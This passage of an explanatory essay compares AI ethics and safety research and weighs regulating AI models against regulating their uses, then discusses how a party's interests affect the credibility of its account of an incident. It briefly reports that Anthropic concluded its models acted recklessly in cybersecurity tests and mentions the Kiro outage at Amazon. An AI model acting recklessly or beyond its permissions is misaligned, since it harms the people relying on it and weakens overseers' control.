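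A follow-up paper, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), compares 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque models, poor benchmarks and weak governance, but often for different reasons. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that helps a rejected applicant contest a decision, while a safety researcher wants one that helps engineers monitor the model. The two sets of papers have become more similar over the years, although AI writing tools may account for part of that.

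Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one research community. However, 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both communities, so the two are less separate than the collaboration rate alone suggests.

The two communities also compete for money and public attention, which gives them a reason to dispute what "AI safety" covers. In Albergotti (2024), *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, objects to using one name for both preventing extinction and making bank loans fair. He suspects that researchers on bias want a broader definition in order to end work on extinction. Alondra Nelson, Lazar's coauthor, replies that the term was always broad and that others are trying to narrow it. Harding and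 Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose judging every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits, which is sensible but doesn't settle how to divide a limited budget.

### Regulating models or uses

Lawmakers face a similar choice between regulating AI models and regulating their uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare two American bills, neither of which became law, and propose a third approach.

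| What the law targets | Who has the main duties | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Developers | California's SB 1047 (2024) | It is hard to define which models are dangerous |
| Uses | Mainly deployers | Texas's HB 1709 (2025) | It can cover trivial uses, and deployers can't see many defects |
| Large developers | Companies that spend over, say, $1 billion a year on AI research | Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | It leaves out small companies and simple systems |

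SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It would have covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding, would almost certainly have fallen below that threshold.

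HB 1709 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions affecting access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill's definition of a decision was so broad that a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

Their own proposal shows that regulating developers doesn't require a technical explanation of incidents. A developer can fail to vet its staff or let a rival steal a dangerous secret, and no test of a model would reveal either failure. Rules that apply to the whole company could cover both.

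*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) was written on behalf of a16z, a firm that invests in startups. Perault argues that the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. He also says that rules on AI development would hurt startups. The hammer analogy works for deliberate misuse, but if the head flies off in normal use, product liability law can make the manufacturer pay.

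Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, draws the opposite conclusion from a similar concern about costs. Britain regulates only the use of AI, and Ritchie argues that a single regulator for model design could reduce the total burden. This is plausible for checks that thousands of companies would otherwise repeat, but not for risks that differ between companies.

*Responsibility follows control* proposes dividing responsibility according to who controlled each choice. Model developers control training and release, product builders control permissions, and users control whether they deliberately misuse the product. This approach works well for the Kiro outage at Amazon, where the permissions and the tool's behavior were separate choices. It is harder to apply when nobody chose the harmful step. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht warns that autonomous agents blur the usual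 division, in which users are responsible for misuse and developers for failures in advertised use.

Neither approach belongs to one political party. A Democrat wrote SB 1047, and California's Democratic governor vetoed it, partly because it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. A Republican wrote HB 1709. In June 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives released a draft that combined the two approaches. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while states could not regulate model development for three years. States would keep their power over deployment, according to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026). AI Central says the approach leaves development to the builders, which describes the limits on states better than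 it describes the new federal duties. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little.

### What an interest can and can't show

Most parties to an incident could gain from either explanation. OpenAI answered the *Raine* lawsuit partly by blaming how the boy had used ChatGPT. But Dobbe points out that large developers would also benefit from technical standards that let them certify a general-purpose model without examining each use. Air Canada, a deployer, suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this argument. In government, Boris Johnson blamed an algorithm for England's exam grades, while US officials blamed human error for the strike on the school in Minab.

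Rejecting an explanation because of who benefits from it commits the genetic fallacy, which confuses where a claim comes from with whether it is true. However, a speaker's interests are relevant to how much to trust a statement that nobody else can check.

Suppose that a user and a model are equally likely to have caused an incident. If the user was at fault, the company blames the user 99 percent of the time and its own model 1 percent of the time. If the model was at fault, the company still blames the user 80 percent of the time and admits the truth in the other 20 percent. When the company blames the user, the probability that the user was at fault rises only from 50 to 55 percent:

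0.99 / (0.99 + 0.80) ≈ 0.55.

When it blames its own model, the probability that the model was at fault rises to 95 percent:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 0.95.

A company's self-serving statement is weak evidence for its claim, but not evidence against it. An admission is much more informative. Anthropic's eventual conclusion that its models had been reckless in cybersecurity tests is more credible because it was worse for its product, though a company can also benefit from a reputation for candor.

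Interests matter less when outsiders can examine the evidence. Volvo had an obvious interest in the result of its Tempe crash simulation, but outsiders can judge the simulation by its assumptions.

Interests also influence which evidence exists. A developer can test its model thousands of times a day but has little reason to pay outsiders to study its managers. Social scientists can interview a company's customers but usually can't examine how it trained its models. If nobody had both a reason to look for a cause and the access to find it, a lack of published evidence is little reason to think the cause was absent.
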